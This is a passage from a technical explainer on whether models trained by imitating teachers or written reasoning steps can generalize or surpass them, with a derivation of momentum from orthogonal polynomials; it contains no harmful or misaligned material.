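| None | 100 | 100 |
| New pair of known operations | 8.52 | 0.01 |
| One operation instead of two | 0 | 0 |
| Three operations instead of two | 0 | 0.26 |
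| 5% noise in the input | 32.30 | 9.96 |
| 30% noise in the input | 1.09 | 0.22 |

They conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning reproduces patterns from the training data and breaks down outside them. As support they prove a bound on the error on test problems:

$$R_{\text{test}}\le \hat R_{\text{train}}+2B\,\Delta+B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Here $\hat R_{\text{train}}$ is the average loss on the $n$ training examples, $B$ is the largest possible loss, and $\Delta$ measures how much the test problems differ from the training problems, from 0 for no difference to 1. The bound holds with probability $1-\delta$. It guarantees a low error when $\Delta$ is small but does not imply a high error when $\Delta$ is large. Huang and colleagues' copy of gradient descent still works on features with a quite different distribution, where $\Delta$ can be close to 1.

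In the most distant tests, the problem contained an operation that never appeared in training. Nobody could work out what F2 means from examples of F1 alone, so a score of 0% on these tests is no evidence of whether the models can reason.

The missing pair is a fairer test, but as with Takanami and Pehlevan's sorting lists, the training data did not determine the rule. Whenever F2 came first, F1 came second, so a model that always applied F1 after F2 would match every example. It still matters that the model learned this narrow rule, since a model that could apply each operation independently would have handled the new pair easily. But with only four possible pairs, little in the training data favoured the more general rule.

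Fine-tuning quickly corrected the mistake, even when the new pair made up only about 0.015% of the data. Zhao and colleagues regard such fine-tuning as a patch that only slightly widens the range of familiar problems. However, a model that can extend a new pair to other strings from so few examples must already have most of what it needs to handle that pair.

The length tests have a similar weakness, because nothing in the training data showed that length could vary. Models trained only on four-letter strings got every three-letter and five-letter string wrong, typically because they added or dropped letters to make four. Training on inputs of varying length improved the results.

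### Which procedures carry over

Studies with more varied training data find that written steps can teach procedures that work on new problems. In Pengmei and colleagues' experiments, the training data contained each individual fact about 1,000 entities, but multi-step questions about only 90% of them. The test questions covered the other 10%, so the model had to apply a procedure from training to entities that hadn't appeared in such questions. It sorted three entities correctly 92% of the time with written steps and 18% without them. For four entities, accuracy was 83% with steps and 4% without. On questions that follow a chain of relations, such as which country Alice's employer has its headquarters in, written steps raised accuracy from 0% to 100%.

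They describe the speed of learning with a curve for accuracy after $t$ training steps:

$$\mathrm{Acc}(t)=\frac{L}{1+\exp\left(-s\,(\log_{10}t-\log_{10}t_0)\right)}.$$

$L$ is the accuracy the model eventually reaches, $t_0$ is the training step at which it gets halfway there, and $s$ is the steepness of the rise. On the task of finding the largest of three values, with the smallest amount of multi-step data, written steps reduced $t_0$ from about 120,000 to 16,000 and raised $L$ from 0.60 to 0.94. Pengmei and colleagues compare written steps to a catalyst, which speeds up a chemical reaction by splitting one high energy barrier into lower ones. They fitted this analogy to the curves and did not derive the curves from it.

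Written steps did not help when the model had to find the one entity that meets several conditions. A trace for this task lists all entities that meet each condition, and the answer is the entity that appears in every list. In one version, the model wrote every list correctly for new entities but named the right entity only 1% of the time. It had learned to look up the entities and list them, but not to find the overlap. With an added step that counts how often entities appear, accuracy was still only between 1% and 7%. A model can therefore write correct steps without having learned how to get the answer from them.

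The level of detail in the written steps also matters. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond In-Distribution Success*, trained six-layer transformers on problems of two sizes and tested them on a size in between. In one task, the models had to find the length of the longest increasing sequence that can be picked from a list without reordering it. After training on lists of 4 and 16 numbers, models without written steps solved 97% of problems with those lengths but 14% of problems with 10 numbers. With full written steps, accuracy on the new length was 75%, even though the intermediate results also had to be correct. In a task that involved counting paths, written steps raised accuracy on the new size from 21% to 81%.

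Randomly removing steps from the training traces reduced these gains, and more data did not make up for the missing steps. Repeating the relevant information within each step also helped. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Phi-3.5-mini to recover equations from data and then use them. In one version of the task, repeating the conditions of each subtask raised the model's accuracy on new problem sizes from 12.6% to about 95%.

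These tests are milder than those of Zhao and colleagues, because the new sizes lie between the trained ones. The steps for a 10-number list are the same as those for the first 10 numbers of a 16-number list, so the model had already been trained on every stage of the computation and mainly had to learn to stop in a new place.

Going beyond the largest training size is harder. Altabaa, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning* (2025). They gave models networks of arithmetic formulas in which each variable depends on others, and counted a problem as solved only if every value was right. They trained on problems with up to 32 variables. The best model with written steps was nearly perfect up to that size and still managed problems with up to about 40 variables, but its accuracy fell rapidly beyond that.

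The steps themselves do not seem to be the obstacle, since a different architecture solved problems with 128 variables almost perfectly after training on the same sizes. It applies the same block of layers repeatedly, and each pass works out the variables that depend on those already known. The training loss covers these values after every pass. Between passes, the model converts its internal numbers into discrete symbols, which removes small errors before they build up as they do in a faulty copy of gradient descent. Altabaa and colleagues also corrupted some values during training to teach the model to repair mistakes. A version without discrete symbols did better than a model trained on written steps, but its accuracy still declined on larger problems. The researchers designed the symbols for this task and scaled the number of passes to the depth of each problem, so the result shows that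 a transformer can learn a general procedure from supervised steps if its design gives it considerable help.

### What small models can show about large ones

Researchers who train a small model from scratch know every example it has seen, so they can be sure which test problems are new. With an artificial task, they can also have a program check every step. Experiments with these controls can refute general claims. For instance, the maze experiments show that a correct answer does not prove that the steps before it were valid, and that traces can help for reasons unrelated to their content.

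The small maze model's results are not enough to show that large models fail to learn procedures from written steps. A pretrained model already has many operations available and may only need to learn how to combine them, which may be why Qwen3-8B benefited from the content of correct traces when the small maze model did not. However, Valmeekam and colleagues report that a 2026 companion study, which fine-tuned pretrained models on question answering, found results similar to those for their small models.

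Zhao and colleagues found the same failures in models from 62,000 to 3 billion parameters, which suggests that size alone does not help when the training data remain narrow. The LLaMA and Qwen models they fine-tuned were larger and had broad earlier training, but the fine-tuning used about 3 million examples in a single format (24,000 updates on 128 examples each). Such narrow fine-tuning could train even a capable model to write two steps whatever the question, so the failures are clearer evidence of its effect than of any limit of the pretrained models.

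In October 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated matrix multiplication method that was faster than any known before, which is also hard to reconcile with the general claim that large models only reproduce patterns from their training data. But this does not show that a model can learn a procedure from written steps and then improve on it, because the model's training included far more than recorded runs of a known algorithm.

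## How copying alone can produce a better performer than the teacher

In several experiments, models trained only on a teacher's output outperformed the teacher. Working out exactly what imitation training optimizes helps explain how this can happen.

### What a perfect copy is

Let $c$ be everything the model can see when it predicts a step, and let $s$ be the step the teacher took. The same $c$ can come with different steps, because the teacher may act partly at random or use information the model lacks. Write $f$ for the model's output given $c$ and $m=\mathbb E[s]$ for the teacher's average step given $c$. Then the expected squared error is

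$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb E\|f-s\|^2&=\|f-m\|^2+2(f-m)^\top\mathbb E[m-s]+\mathbb E\|m-s\|^2\\&=\|f-m\|^2+\mathbb E\|m-s\|^2.\end{aligned}$$

The middle term is zero because $s$ equals $m$ on average. The last term doesn't depend on the model, so the loss is smallest when $f=m$, which means a perfect copy outputs the teacher's average step.

A language model outputs probabilities, and its usual loss, cross-entropy, is smallest when its probabilities match the teacher's. If the teacher continues one way 70% of the time and another way 30%, a perfect copy does the same.

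Lin, Bai and Mei (2023) proved a version of this in *Transformers as Decision Makers* for transformers that train on records of decisions. With enough data and a suitable network, the model imitates the expert's expected behaviour given the history so far. The model reproduces the expert's own algorithm if the expert uses only that history, but the result can be better if the expert knows more. In *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer on optimal actions and proved that it can learn faster than the algorithms that generated the rest of its data. But this gain requires a better training target, as does Cai and Cao's truth-supervised stage.

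A copy that learns its teacher's average step can slightly outperform the teacher if the teacher is noisy. Suppose the teacher is a noisy version of GD. In the two-weight problem, GD moves the second weight from 0.4 to 0.72, but the noisy teacher outputs 0.52 or 0.92 with equal probability. The true value is 2, so the teacher's mean squared error is about 1.68. The copy outputs 0.72 every time and has a squared error of 1.64. It has recovered plain GD from noisy records, which is an improvement on the teacher but not a new algorithm. Ordinary GD has no noise, so averaging its steps would not improve on it.

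### Averaging out errors

A model that outputs probabilities doesn't get even this benefit automatically, because it reproduces the teacher's mistakes as often as the teacher makes them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, considered $k$ experts who are equally likely to have produced any given training example. If $R$ is the average score, a perfect copy achieves

$$R(\text{copy})=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^kR(\text{expert }i)\le\max_i R(\text{expert }i).$$

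The copy can beat the best expert if researchers lower its sampling temperature after training. Temperature controls how random the model's choices are. At temperature 1, the model samples from the probabilities it learned. Near temperature 0, it almost always picks the most likely output, which works like a vote among the experts.

For example, suppose three teachers solve three equally common kinds of problem, A, B and C, and each teacher always fails on one kind. With separate errors, each teacher fails on a different kind. With a shared error, teacher 1 fails on A, while teachers 2 and 3 both fail on C and give the same wrong answer. The table shows the probability that a perfect copy assigns to the right answer.

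| Kind of problem | Separate errors | Shared error |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| B | 2/3 | 1 |
| C | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Accuracy at temperature 1 | 67% | 67% |
| Accuracy near temperature 0 | 100% | 67% |

Every teacher scores 67% in both cases. When the teachers make different errors, the right answer is always the most likely one, so the copy scores 100%. But if they all get C wrong, the copy always does too, and voting doesn't improve on the teachers' score.

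The right answer only needs more probability than any other single answer, even if that is less than half. Suppose two players each find the best move 40% of the time and otherwise make their own favourite blunder. A model that copies both equally gives the best move a 40% probability and each blunder 30%. Near temperature 0, it almost always plays the best move, which neither player does reliably.

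Zhang and colleagues tested this on chess. They trained transformers with 50 million parameters on games from the website Lichess, using only games by players below a certain rating. The training data included the moves and results but no evaluation of the moves. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about a 1500 level. In the 1000 model's games, lowering the temperature raised the share of moves matching the chess program Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. Most of the benefit came from large improvements in a few positions, as one would expect if the vote mainly prevents occasional blunders.

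The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues found less variety in these players' moves, at least in common positions, and suggest this is why. A 1000-rated player may resemble a 1500-rated player who sometimes blunders at random. But many 1500-rated players probably share the errors that keep them from reaching 2000.

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for ways around shared errors. They simulated experts who write about fictional people and places, and trained language models on the resulting text. When the experts' errors were independent, 100 experts who each got only 20% of the facts right were enough to train a model that got more than 80% right. When non-experts shared misconceptions, the model could still do well if experts wrote more often about subjects they knew. Most of the text on any subject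 then came from experts who knew it, so the learned probabilities favoured the right answer. The inequality above doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that every expert contributes equally to every subject.

Abreu and colleagues also asked questions that no single expert could answer, because each required two facts known to different experts. A model that had to answer directly got 34% right, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut. Accuracy rose above 60% when the model wrote out the intermediate fact, since each step was then a fact that one of the experts knew. The answers were new, but the training data already contained examples of combining two facts. Abreu and colleagues note that their framework doesn't cover the discovery of new skills.

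In the chess experiments, the student runs the old procedure with fewer mistakes. Zhang and colleagues say their results show the removal of errors and are not evidence of solutions beyond a human expert. A model that copies GD does not get even this benefit. GD's weakness in the two-weight problem is that it corrects the second weight too slowly. It does this in every recorded run, so voting cannot remove the error.

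### Leaving out steps

If every record shows the same slow progress, researchers can speed it up by leaving out some of the steps. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, did this with a teacher that is itself a learning algorithm. They ran a reinforcement learning algorithm, which gradually changes an agent's behaviour in response to rewards, on many tasks and saved the complete learning histories, from the first clumsy attempts to the last successful ones. They then trained a transformer to predict each action $a_t$ from the history $h_{t-1}$ and the current observation $o_t$, by minimising

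$$-\sum_t\log P(a_t\mid h_{t-1},o_t).$$

The transformer's parameters stay fixed on a new task. It acts, reads its past actions and rewards, and improves as this history grows. To do this well, it needs a history of several episodes, or attempts at the task. Training on records of agents that had already mastered their tasks mostly failed, because the agents in these records never search for the goal.

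In one experiment, the agent had to find an invisible key and then an invisible door in a 9 × 9 room. The teacher, the algorithm A3C, practised on 2,048 versions of this task for 2,000 episodes each. Laskin and colleagues kept every tenth episode, so the transformer trained on histories of 200 episodes in which behaviour improved about ten times as fast. On new versions of the task, the transformer learned much faster than A3C.

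The same trick applied to GD would mean keeping every third estimate. Each recorded step would remove 99.2% of the error in the first weight and 48.8% of the error in the second, and three steps would bring the squared distance from the truth below 0.1, where GD needs nine. However, the one-layer network from Huang and colleagues' experiments could not copy these steps, because it can perform only one GD update per pass. A deeper network could, but it might be doing three GD updates inside each written step, which would reduce the number of written steps but not the amount of computation.

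When the teacher is A3C, the transformer does need fewer episodes. *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for In-Context Model-Based Planning* (2025) points out that algorithms like A3C change their behaviour gradually, sometimes by design. One successful episode shows where the key is, but A3C becomes only slightly more likely to go there. A transformer trained on thousands of similar rooms can probably make better use of the same episode.

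The transformer in Laskin and colleagues' experiments also gains because each training history leaves out most of the experience behind it. Their main A3C teacher combined what 100 parallel agents learned, but each saved history contained only one agent's experience. That agent seems to learn quickly because the experience of the other 99 is missing. A transformer that matches this pace on its own therefore needs far less experience than the 100 agents together.

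*Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* (2025) found that learning becomes unstable if the histories are thinned too much. In Laskin and colleagues' experiments, the transformer learned faster than its teacher, A3C, but A3C reached slightly better final performance.

Of all the ways to outperform a teacher by copying, training on a record with episodes removed comes closest to producing a new procedure, since A3C never responds so strongly to so few episodes. But the improvement came from the researchers' choice of which episodes to drop, and the student goes through the same stages of behaviour as its teacher, only faster. A thinned GD record likewise contains only estimates that GD produced, so it contains no example of a different path to the answer.

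### A student that already knows more

The training data matter less if the student knows things the teacher doesn't. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this at OpenAI as a model for humans supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. They fine-tuned a small language model on a task, used it to label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger pretrained model on these labels, errors included. They measured success by the share of the performance gap the student recovered:

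$$\frac{\text{student}-\text{weak teacher}}{\text{same student trained on correct labels}-\text{weak teacher}}.$$

If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 75%, and the same student would have scored 90% if trained on correct labels, then the student has recovered half of the gap between 60% and 90%.

Students beat their teachers in almost every setting. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered anywhere from almost none of it with the weakest teachers to over 40% when teacher and student were closer in size. They usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which of two ChatGPT responses people prefer.

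Burns and colleagues note that unlimited training data should lead the student to reproduce the teacher's labels exactly, mistakes included, in which case it would recover none of the gap. The students did better because they copied their teachers incompletely. When the teacher was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. Larger students also copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes than smaller ones. Adding a loss term that favoured the student's own confident predictions raised the share of the gap to the weakest teacher that the largest student recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, although this is no longer pure copying.

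An imperfect copy of the teacher can be closer to the truth than the teacher is. Suppose the correct answer is at (0, 0), the teacher's answer is at (3, 4), and the student's prior knowledge restricts it to points on the horizontal axis. The closest the student can get to the teacher's answer is (3, 0). The teacher's squared error is 25 and the student's is 9. The difference, 16, equals the squared distance between their answers, which measures how much they disagree. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves a related result for models that output probabilities. Under certain assumptions, the student beats its teacher by at least their disagreement. The assumptions matter because a student whose prior knowledge is wrong can disagree with its teacher and be worse.

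Other theoretical work describes what the student and teacher each contribute. In *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), the student already has a difficult, general skill from pretraining and learns an easier, specialised one from the teacher. Too much training on the teacher's labels can make the student lose the difficult skill. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also attributes the gains to complementary knowledge. A student with 60% accuracy can learn from a teacher with 70% and reach 75%, because each has knowledge the other lacks.

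Written steps seem to make it easier for the student to use what it knows. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) found that students improved on mathematics problems when they trained on a weak teacher's written reasoning, but ended up worse than the teacher when they trained on its answers alone. A solution with a wrong answer may still contain many correct steps that the student can learn from, while the wrong answer alone teaches it nothing useful.

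*Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) tested this more directly. The student was a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters. The main teacher had 1.5 billion and had already learned to write long solutions through reinforcement learning. The teacher solved 59.0% of problems on the MATH benchmark, slightly fewer than the student did before training.

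| Training of the 7-billion-parameter student | Accuracy on MATH (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 60.2 |
| All solutions from the 1.5-billion-parameter teacher | 71.2 |
| Only its solutions with wrong answers | 70.2 |
| Only its solutions with correct answers | 79.0 |
| All solutions from a 0.5-billion-parameter teacher | 52.0 |
| Reinforcement learning on the student itself | 80.2 |

Training on solutions with wrong answers helped almost as much as training on the full set. Training on only the correct solutions helped more, but selecting them requires knowing the answers, as it does in filtered self-training. The smallest teacher solved only 32.2% of the problems, and its student beat it but did worse than before training.

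In one example that Yuan and colleagues examined, the teacher wrote a well-structured solution with an arithmetic mistake. The trained student kept the structure and got the arithmetic right. Its solution was 984 tokens long, compared with 307 before training. If this example is typical, the student learned from the teacher to work through a problem at length and relied on its own arithmetic. It follows the teacher's procedure with fewer mistakes, though working at such length may be new for the student itself. (*Allspark* (2026) reports that a weak model can also help a stronger one without any copying, if the two take turns writing a chain of thought and only the weak one is trained.)

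None of this could help Huang and colleagues' network go beyond gradient descent. The network starts with no knowledge of regression and can represent gradient descent exactly, so more training only makes it a closer copy.

### When the better performer is the worse teacher

If copying transfers a way of working and not just correct answers, the best performer may not be the best teacher. In *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026), Yang, Tao and colleagues compared four language models as teachers for agents that solve computing problems by typing commands into a terminal. They collected about 8,100 successful runs per teacher on the same tasks and used them to fine-tune two smaller models. The scores are percentages on the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0. The third column gives the share of the teacher's actions that followed a check of the relevant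 file or folder.

| Teacher | Teacher's score | Actions after a relevant check (%) | 8-billion-parameter student | 32-billion-parameter student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4 | 2.5 | 5.6 | 15.5 |
| GLM-5 | 56.2 | 7.3 | 8.6 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 52.5 | 6.5 | 8.6 | 17.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.3 | 13.4 | 10.5 | 20.6 |

Students of the weakest teacher did best, while those of the strongest teacher did worst. All the students performed far worse than their teachers, so they had learned only part of the old procedure.

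DeepSeek's runs were longer and contained more recoveries from errors, but neither difference seems to explain the result. Among DeepSeek's successful runs on the same difficult tasks, the shortest made better training data than the longest. DeepSeek also remained the best teacher when Yang and colleagues used only runs without error messages.

They attribute the difference to how often a teacher checks the state of the computer before acting. This fits the account of imitation above, in which the model can only copy what it can predict from the visible context. When a strong teacher edits a file correctly without looking at it, a weaker student can't learn from the record how to choose the edit. The student can learn both to read the file and to base its edit on the contents if the teacher reads the file first.

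Two experiments support this explanation. In the first, Yang and colleagues left DeepSeek's checks in the text but stopped training the student to produce them. The larger student's score fell from 20.6% to 13.8%. Part of this drop may come from training on fewer steps, but when they removed equal numbers of steps from the loss, leaving out relevant checks still hurt performance more than leaving out other checks. In the second experiment, they instructed Claude to inspect the files before changing anything. The share of actions that followed a relevant check rose from 2.5% to 6.6%, and the larger student's score rose by about four percentage points to 19.5%.

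Claude Opus 4.6 had also generated the training tasks, so it may have been unusually good at guessing what the files contained. This could have made it skip checks more often than it otherwise would, and the teachers might rank differently on tasks from another source.

A low training loss doesn't mean the teacher is good. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) compared students trained on long solutions from two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss. The students trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions reached a much lower training loss but did worse on new problems than those trained on gpt-oss's. The loss measures how well a student predicts its teacher's steps, and those steps can be easy to predict even when the teacher's way of reasoning generalizes poorly.

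## Why momentum reaches the answer in fewer steps than gradient descent

GD is slow because one learning rate has to suit every direction. The Heavy-Ball method eases this problem by adding a multiple of the previous move to each update:

$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\alpha_t\,S(w_t-w^\star)+\beta_t\,(w_t-w_{t-1}).$$

Here $w^\star$ is the vector of true weights and $S(w_t-w^\star)$ is the gradient, which can be computed from the examples without knowing $w^\star$. The learning rate is $\alpha_t$ and the momentum coefficient is $\beta_t$. When $\beta_t=0$, the update is plain gradient descent.

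The usual reference for momentum is Polyak (1964), *Some methods of speeding up the convergence of iteration methods*. Polyak observed that methods which use only the latest estimate are simple but often very slow, while some that also use earlier estimates converge much faster and are only slightly more complicated. An article on ICLR Blogposts traces momentum back further, to Frankel's 1950s method for solving linear equations.

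If the eigenvalues of $S$ lie between $\ell$ and $L$, Polyak's version starts with one GD update at learning rate $2/(L+\ell)$ and then uses the constants

$$\alpha=\left(\frac{2}{\sqrt L+\sqrt\ell}\right)^2,\qquad \beta=\left(\frac{\sqrt L-\sqrt\ell}{\sqrt L+\sqrt\ell}\right)^2.$$

In the two-weight problem from the first section, the eigenvalues are 2 and 0.5, so the first step uses a learning rate of 0.8 and later steps use $\alpha=8/9$ and $\beta=1/9$. The table gives the squared distance from the true weights (3, 2).

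| Step | GD, $\eta=0.4$ | GD, $\eta=0.8$ | Heavy-Ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| 1 | 2.92 | 4.68 | 4.68 |
| 2 | 1.65 | 1.68 | 1.08 |
| 3 | 1.05 | 0.61 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.035 |

Under Heavy-Ball, the second weight goes 0.80, 1.42, 1.75, 1.90. Its moves all go in the same direction, so adding part of the previous move to each new one speeds it up. The first weight overshoots and goes 4.80, 2.13, 3.38, 2.84. Its moves alternate in direction, so part of the previous move cancels part of the new one and makes the swings smaller. Heavy-Ball brings the squared distance under 0.1 in four updates, while GD takes five with a learning rate of 0.8 and nine with 0.4.

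### The error as a polynomial

One GD update multiplies the error by $I-\eta S$. Starting from an estimate of zero, $t$ updates therefore give

$$w^\star-w_t=(I-\eta S)^t\,w^\star,\qquad w_t=\left(I-(I-\eta S)^t\right)w^\star.$$

Both expressions are polynomials in $S$ applied to the true weights. After two updates, the estimate is $(2\eta S-\eta^2S^2)\,w^\star$. Heavy-Ball estimates are also polynomials in $S$, because each update only combines earlier estimates and applies $S$ once more. Cai and Cao prove that every estimate their transformer produces during training has this form too, so the same mathematics applies to the teacher, the student and Heavy-Ball.

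For all of these methods, the error after $t$ steps is $w^\star-w_t=P_t(S)\,w^\star$, where $P_t$ is a polynomial of degree at most $t$. In a direction with eigenvalue $\lambda$, the method multiplies the initial error by $P_t(\lambda)$. For gradient descent, $P_t(\lambda)=(1-\eta\lambda)^t$. Every such polynomial equals 1 at $\lambda=0$, because the examples contain no information about a direction with eigenvalue zero, so the error there cannot change.

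A fast method corresponds to a polynomial that equals 1 at $\lambda=0$ and is small at the eigenvalues. In the two-weight problem, $(1-\lambda/2)(1-2\lambda)$ is zero at both eigenvalues, so two GD updates with learning rates 0.5 and 2 solve the problem exactly, moving from (0, 0) to (3, 0.5) and then to (3, 2). But those learning rates fit only problems with these two eigenvalues. Conjugate gradient, a classical method, computes new coefficients for each problem. A method with coefficients fixed in advance, like GD or Heavy-Ball, needs a polynomial that is small across the whole range of eigenvalues likely to occur.

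### Where the eigenvalues lie

For random examples, that range is known quite precisely. Suppose the features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and $n$ and $d$ are both large with a fixed ratio $r=d/n$ below 1. The eigenvalues of $S$ then follow the Marchenko-Pastur law, a distribution with density

$$\frac{\sqrt{(L-\lambda)(\lambda-\ell)}}{2\pi r\lambda}\quad\text{between}\quad \ell=(1-\sqrt r)^2\ \text{ and }\ L=(1+\sqrt r)^2.$$

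With ten examples per weight, $r=0.1$, which is the largest ratio that Cai and Cao's theorem allows. The eigenvalues then lie between about 0.47 and 1.73.

The comparison below depends only on the averages of $\lambda$, $\lambda^2$, $\lambda^3$ and $\lambda^4$, which are $1$, $1+r$, $1+3r+r^2$ and $1+6r+6r^2+r^3$. At $r=0.1$, these are 1, 1.1, 1.31 and 1.661.

Pedregosa and Scieur (2020), in *Average-case Acceleration Through Spectral Density Estimation*, connected such a distribution to the expected error of a method. If the true weights have no preferred direction, every eigenvalue direction counts equally, and the share of the initial squared error that remains after $t$ steps is on average

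$$E_t=\int P_t(\lambda)^2\,d\mu(\lambda),$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution of the eigenvalues. The method enters only through $P_t$ and the difficulty of the problems only through $\mu$.

### Why the best polynomials give Heavy-Ball

The best method for $t$ steps is the polynomial of degree $t$ that makes $E_t$ smallest. To recognise it, compare $P_t$ with any competitor of the same degree. Both equal 1 at zero, so they differ by $\lambda R(\lambda)$, where $R$ has degree at most $t-1$. The competitor's error is

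$$\int (P_t+\lambda R)^2\,d\mu=\int P_t^2\,d\mu+2\int P_tR\,\lambda\,d\mu+\int\lambda^2R^2\,d\mu.$$

The last term is never negative, so if the middle term is zero for every $R$ of lower degree than $P_t$, no competitor can do better. The best polynomials are therefore those with $\int P_tR\,\lambda\,d\mu=0$ for all such $R$, which means they are orthogonal with respect to the weight $\lambda\,d\mu$.

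Orthogonal polynomials have a useful property: each one follows from the previous two. The product $\lambda P_t$ has degree $t+1$, so it is some combination of $P_{t+1},P_t,\dots,P_0$. The amount of $P_j$ in this combination is proportional to

$$\int(\lambda P_t)\,P_j\,\lambda\,d\mu=\int P_t\,(\lambda P_j)\,\lambda\,d\mu.$$

If $j$ is smaller than $t-1$, then $\lambda P_j$ has a lower degree than $P_t$ and the integral is zero. Only $P_{t+1}$, $P_t$ and $P_{t-1}$ remain. Solving for $P_{t+1}$, and using the fact that all three equal 1 at zero, gives the three-term recurrence

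$$P_{t+1}(\lambda)=(1+\beta_t-\alpha_t\lambda)\,P_t(\lambda)-\beta_t\,P_{t-1}(\lambda).$$

Replacing each $P_t(S)\,w^\star$ with the error $w^\star-w_t$ turns this line into the Heavy-Ball update at the start of the section, with coefficients that change from step to step. Pedregosa and Scieur proved that no method that builds its estimates from gradients alone, using coefficients chosen in advance, has a lower expected error. Such a method could combine all its earlier estimates, but the best one needs only the latest two.

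The argument works for any distribution of eigenvalues. Cai and Cao use this to show that the best polynomials are still Heavy-Ball steps, with slightly different coefficients, when $n$ and $d$ are finite and the Marchenko-Pastur law holds only approximately.

### Ten examples per weight

At $r=0.1$ the first two steps take only a few lines. One GD update with learning rate $\eta$ leaves on average

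$$\int(1-\eta\lambda)^2\,d\mu=1-2\eta+1.1\,\eta^2$$

of the squared error. With $\eta=0.5$, the learning rate of the teacher in Cai and Cao's experiments, this is 0.275. The best choice is $\eta=1/1.1\approx0.909$, which leaves 0.091. There is no previous move yet, so the first Heavy-Ball step is simply a GD step with this learning rate.

After two GD updates with $\eta=0.5$, the share is the average of $(1-\lambda/2)^4$:

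$$1-2(1)+1.5(1.1)-0.5(1.31)+0.0625(1.661)\approx0.099.$$

The second Heavy-Ball step uses a learning rate of 0.991 and a momentum coefficient of 0.090. Inserting these into the recurrence gives

$$P_2(\lambda)=1-1.982\,\lambda+0.901\,\lambda^2.$$

Pedregosa and Scieur showed that, for the best polynomials, the average of $P_t^2$ equals the average of $P_t$, so we can compute the remaining share from the average of $P_t$. It is $1-1.982+0.901\times1.1\approx0.009$, less than a tenth of what gradient descent leaves.

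Cai and Cao's appendix implies that the smallest share of the squared error that can remain after any number of steps $k$ is $r^k/(1+r+\dots+r^k)$. The table gives these shares in percent.

| Steps | GD, $\eta=0.5$ | GD, $\eta=0.909$ | Heavy-Ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.5 | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| 2 | 9.9 | 1.6 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 4.0 | 0.34 | 0.090 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 0.079 | 0.0090 |

The middle column helps show how much momentum contributes. The best fixed learning rate is 0.909 for any number of updates, because the weight $\lambda\,d\mu$ is symmetric around $1+r$. At first, most of the improvement over a teacher with $\eta=0.5$ comes from the larger learning rate. At two steps, raising the learning rate cuts the remaining share from 9.9% to 1.6%, and momentum cuts it further to 0.9%. A student could therefore beat this teacher without finding momentum, so a convincing test also has to compare the student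 with well-tuned GD.

Momentum helps more as the number of steps grows. Reducing the squared error to a millionth takes about 19 updates with $\eta=0.5$, 10 with $\eta=0.909$ and 6 with Heavy-Ball.

### Long-run rates

After many GD updates, nearly all the remaining error lies in the directions where it shrinks most slowly, those with eigenvalues close to $\ell$ or $L$. Each update multiplies the squared error there by a constant, which at $r=0.1$ is 0.59 for $\eta=0.5$ and 0.33 for $\eta=0.909$.

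For Heavy-Ball the factor is 0.1. Scieur and Pedregosa (2020), in *Universal Average-Case Optimality of Polyak Momentum*, proved that the coefficients of the best average-case method approach Polyak's constants as the number of steps grows, and that its squared error eventually shrinks by the factor

$$\left(\frac{\sqrt L-\sqrt\ell}{\sqrt L+\sqrt\ell}\right)^2$$

per step. Under the Marchenko-Pastur law this expression is simply $r$. The limiting learning rate is 1, and the limiting momentum coefficient is also $r$. At $r=0.1$ the coefficients converge very quickly, since the third step already uses 0.999 and 0.099.

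The theorem requires only that $\ell$ is above zero and that the density is positive everywhere between $\ell$ and $L$. The shape of the distribution therefore affects the early coefficients but not the values they converge to. The coefficients converge more slowly when the eigenvalues span a wide range, and Scieur and Pedregosa caution that Polyak's constants may then be a poor choice for a small number of steps.

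The average-case method gives up some worst-case performance. Chebyshev polynomials, which are designed for the worst case, are smaller at the ends of the interval, while the average-case polynomials are smaller over most of the rest. In one example from Pedregosa and Scieur, the average-case method's rate per step is about 0.67 on average, compared with 0.74 for Chebyshev (lower is better), but 0.93 in the worst case, compared with 0.88. The average is the sensible measure for random regression problems because the training loss is also an average over problems.

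Real data need not follow the Marchenko-Pastur law, but Pedregosa and Scieur's momentum method designed for that law still converged almost as fast as conjugate gradient on regression with two real datasets. Its performance was mediocre in three of four tests on logistic regression. The loss in logistic regression is not quadratic, so the polynomial argument does not apply and these tests do not contradict it.

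### When momentum stops helping

Momentum's advantage depends on how widely the eigenvalues are spread. In the next table, both methods use their best coefficients, and the last column gives the number of GD steps that match one Heavy-Ball step in the long run.

| $d/n$ | Range of eigenvalues | GD factor | Heavy-Ball factor | GD updates per Heavy-Ball step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
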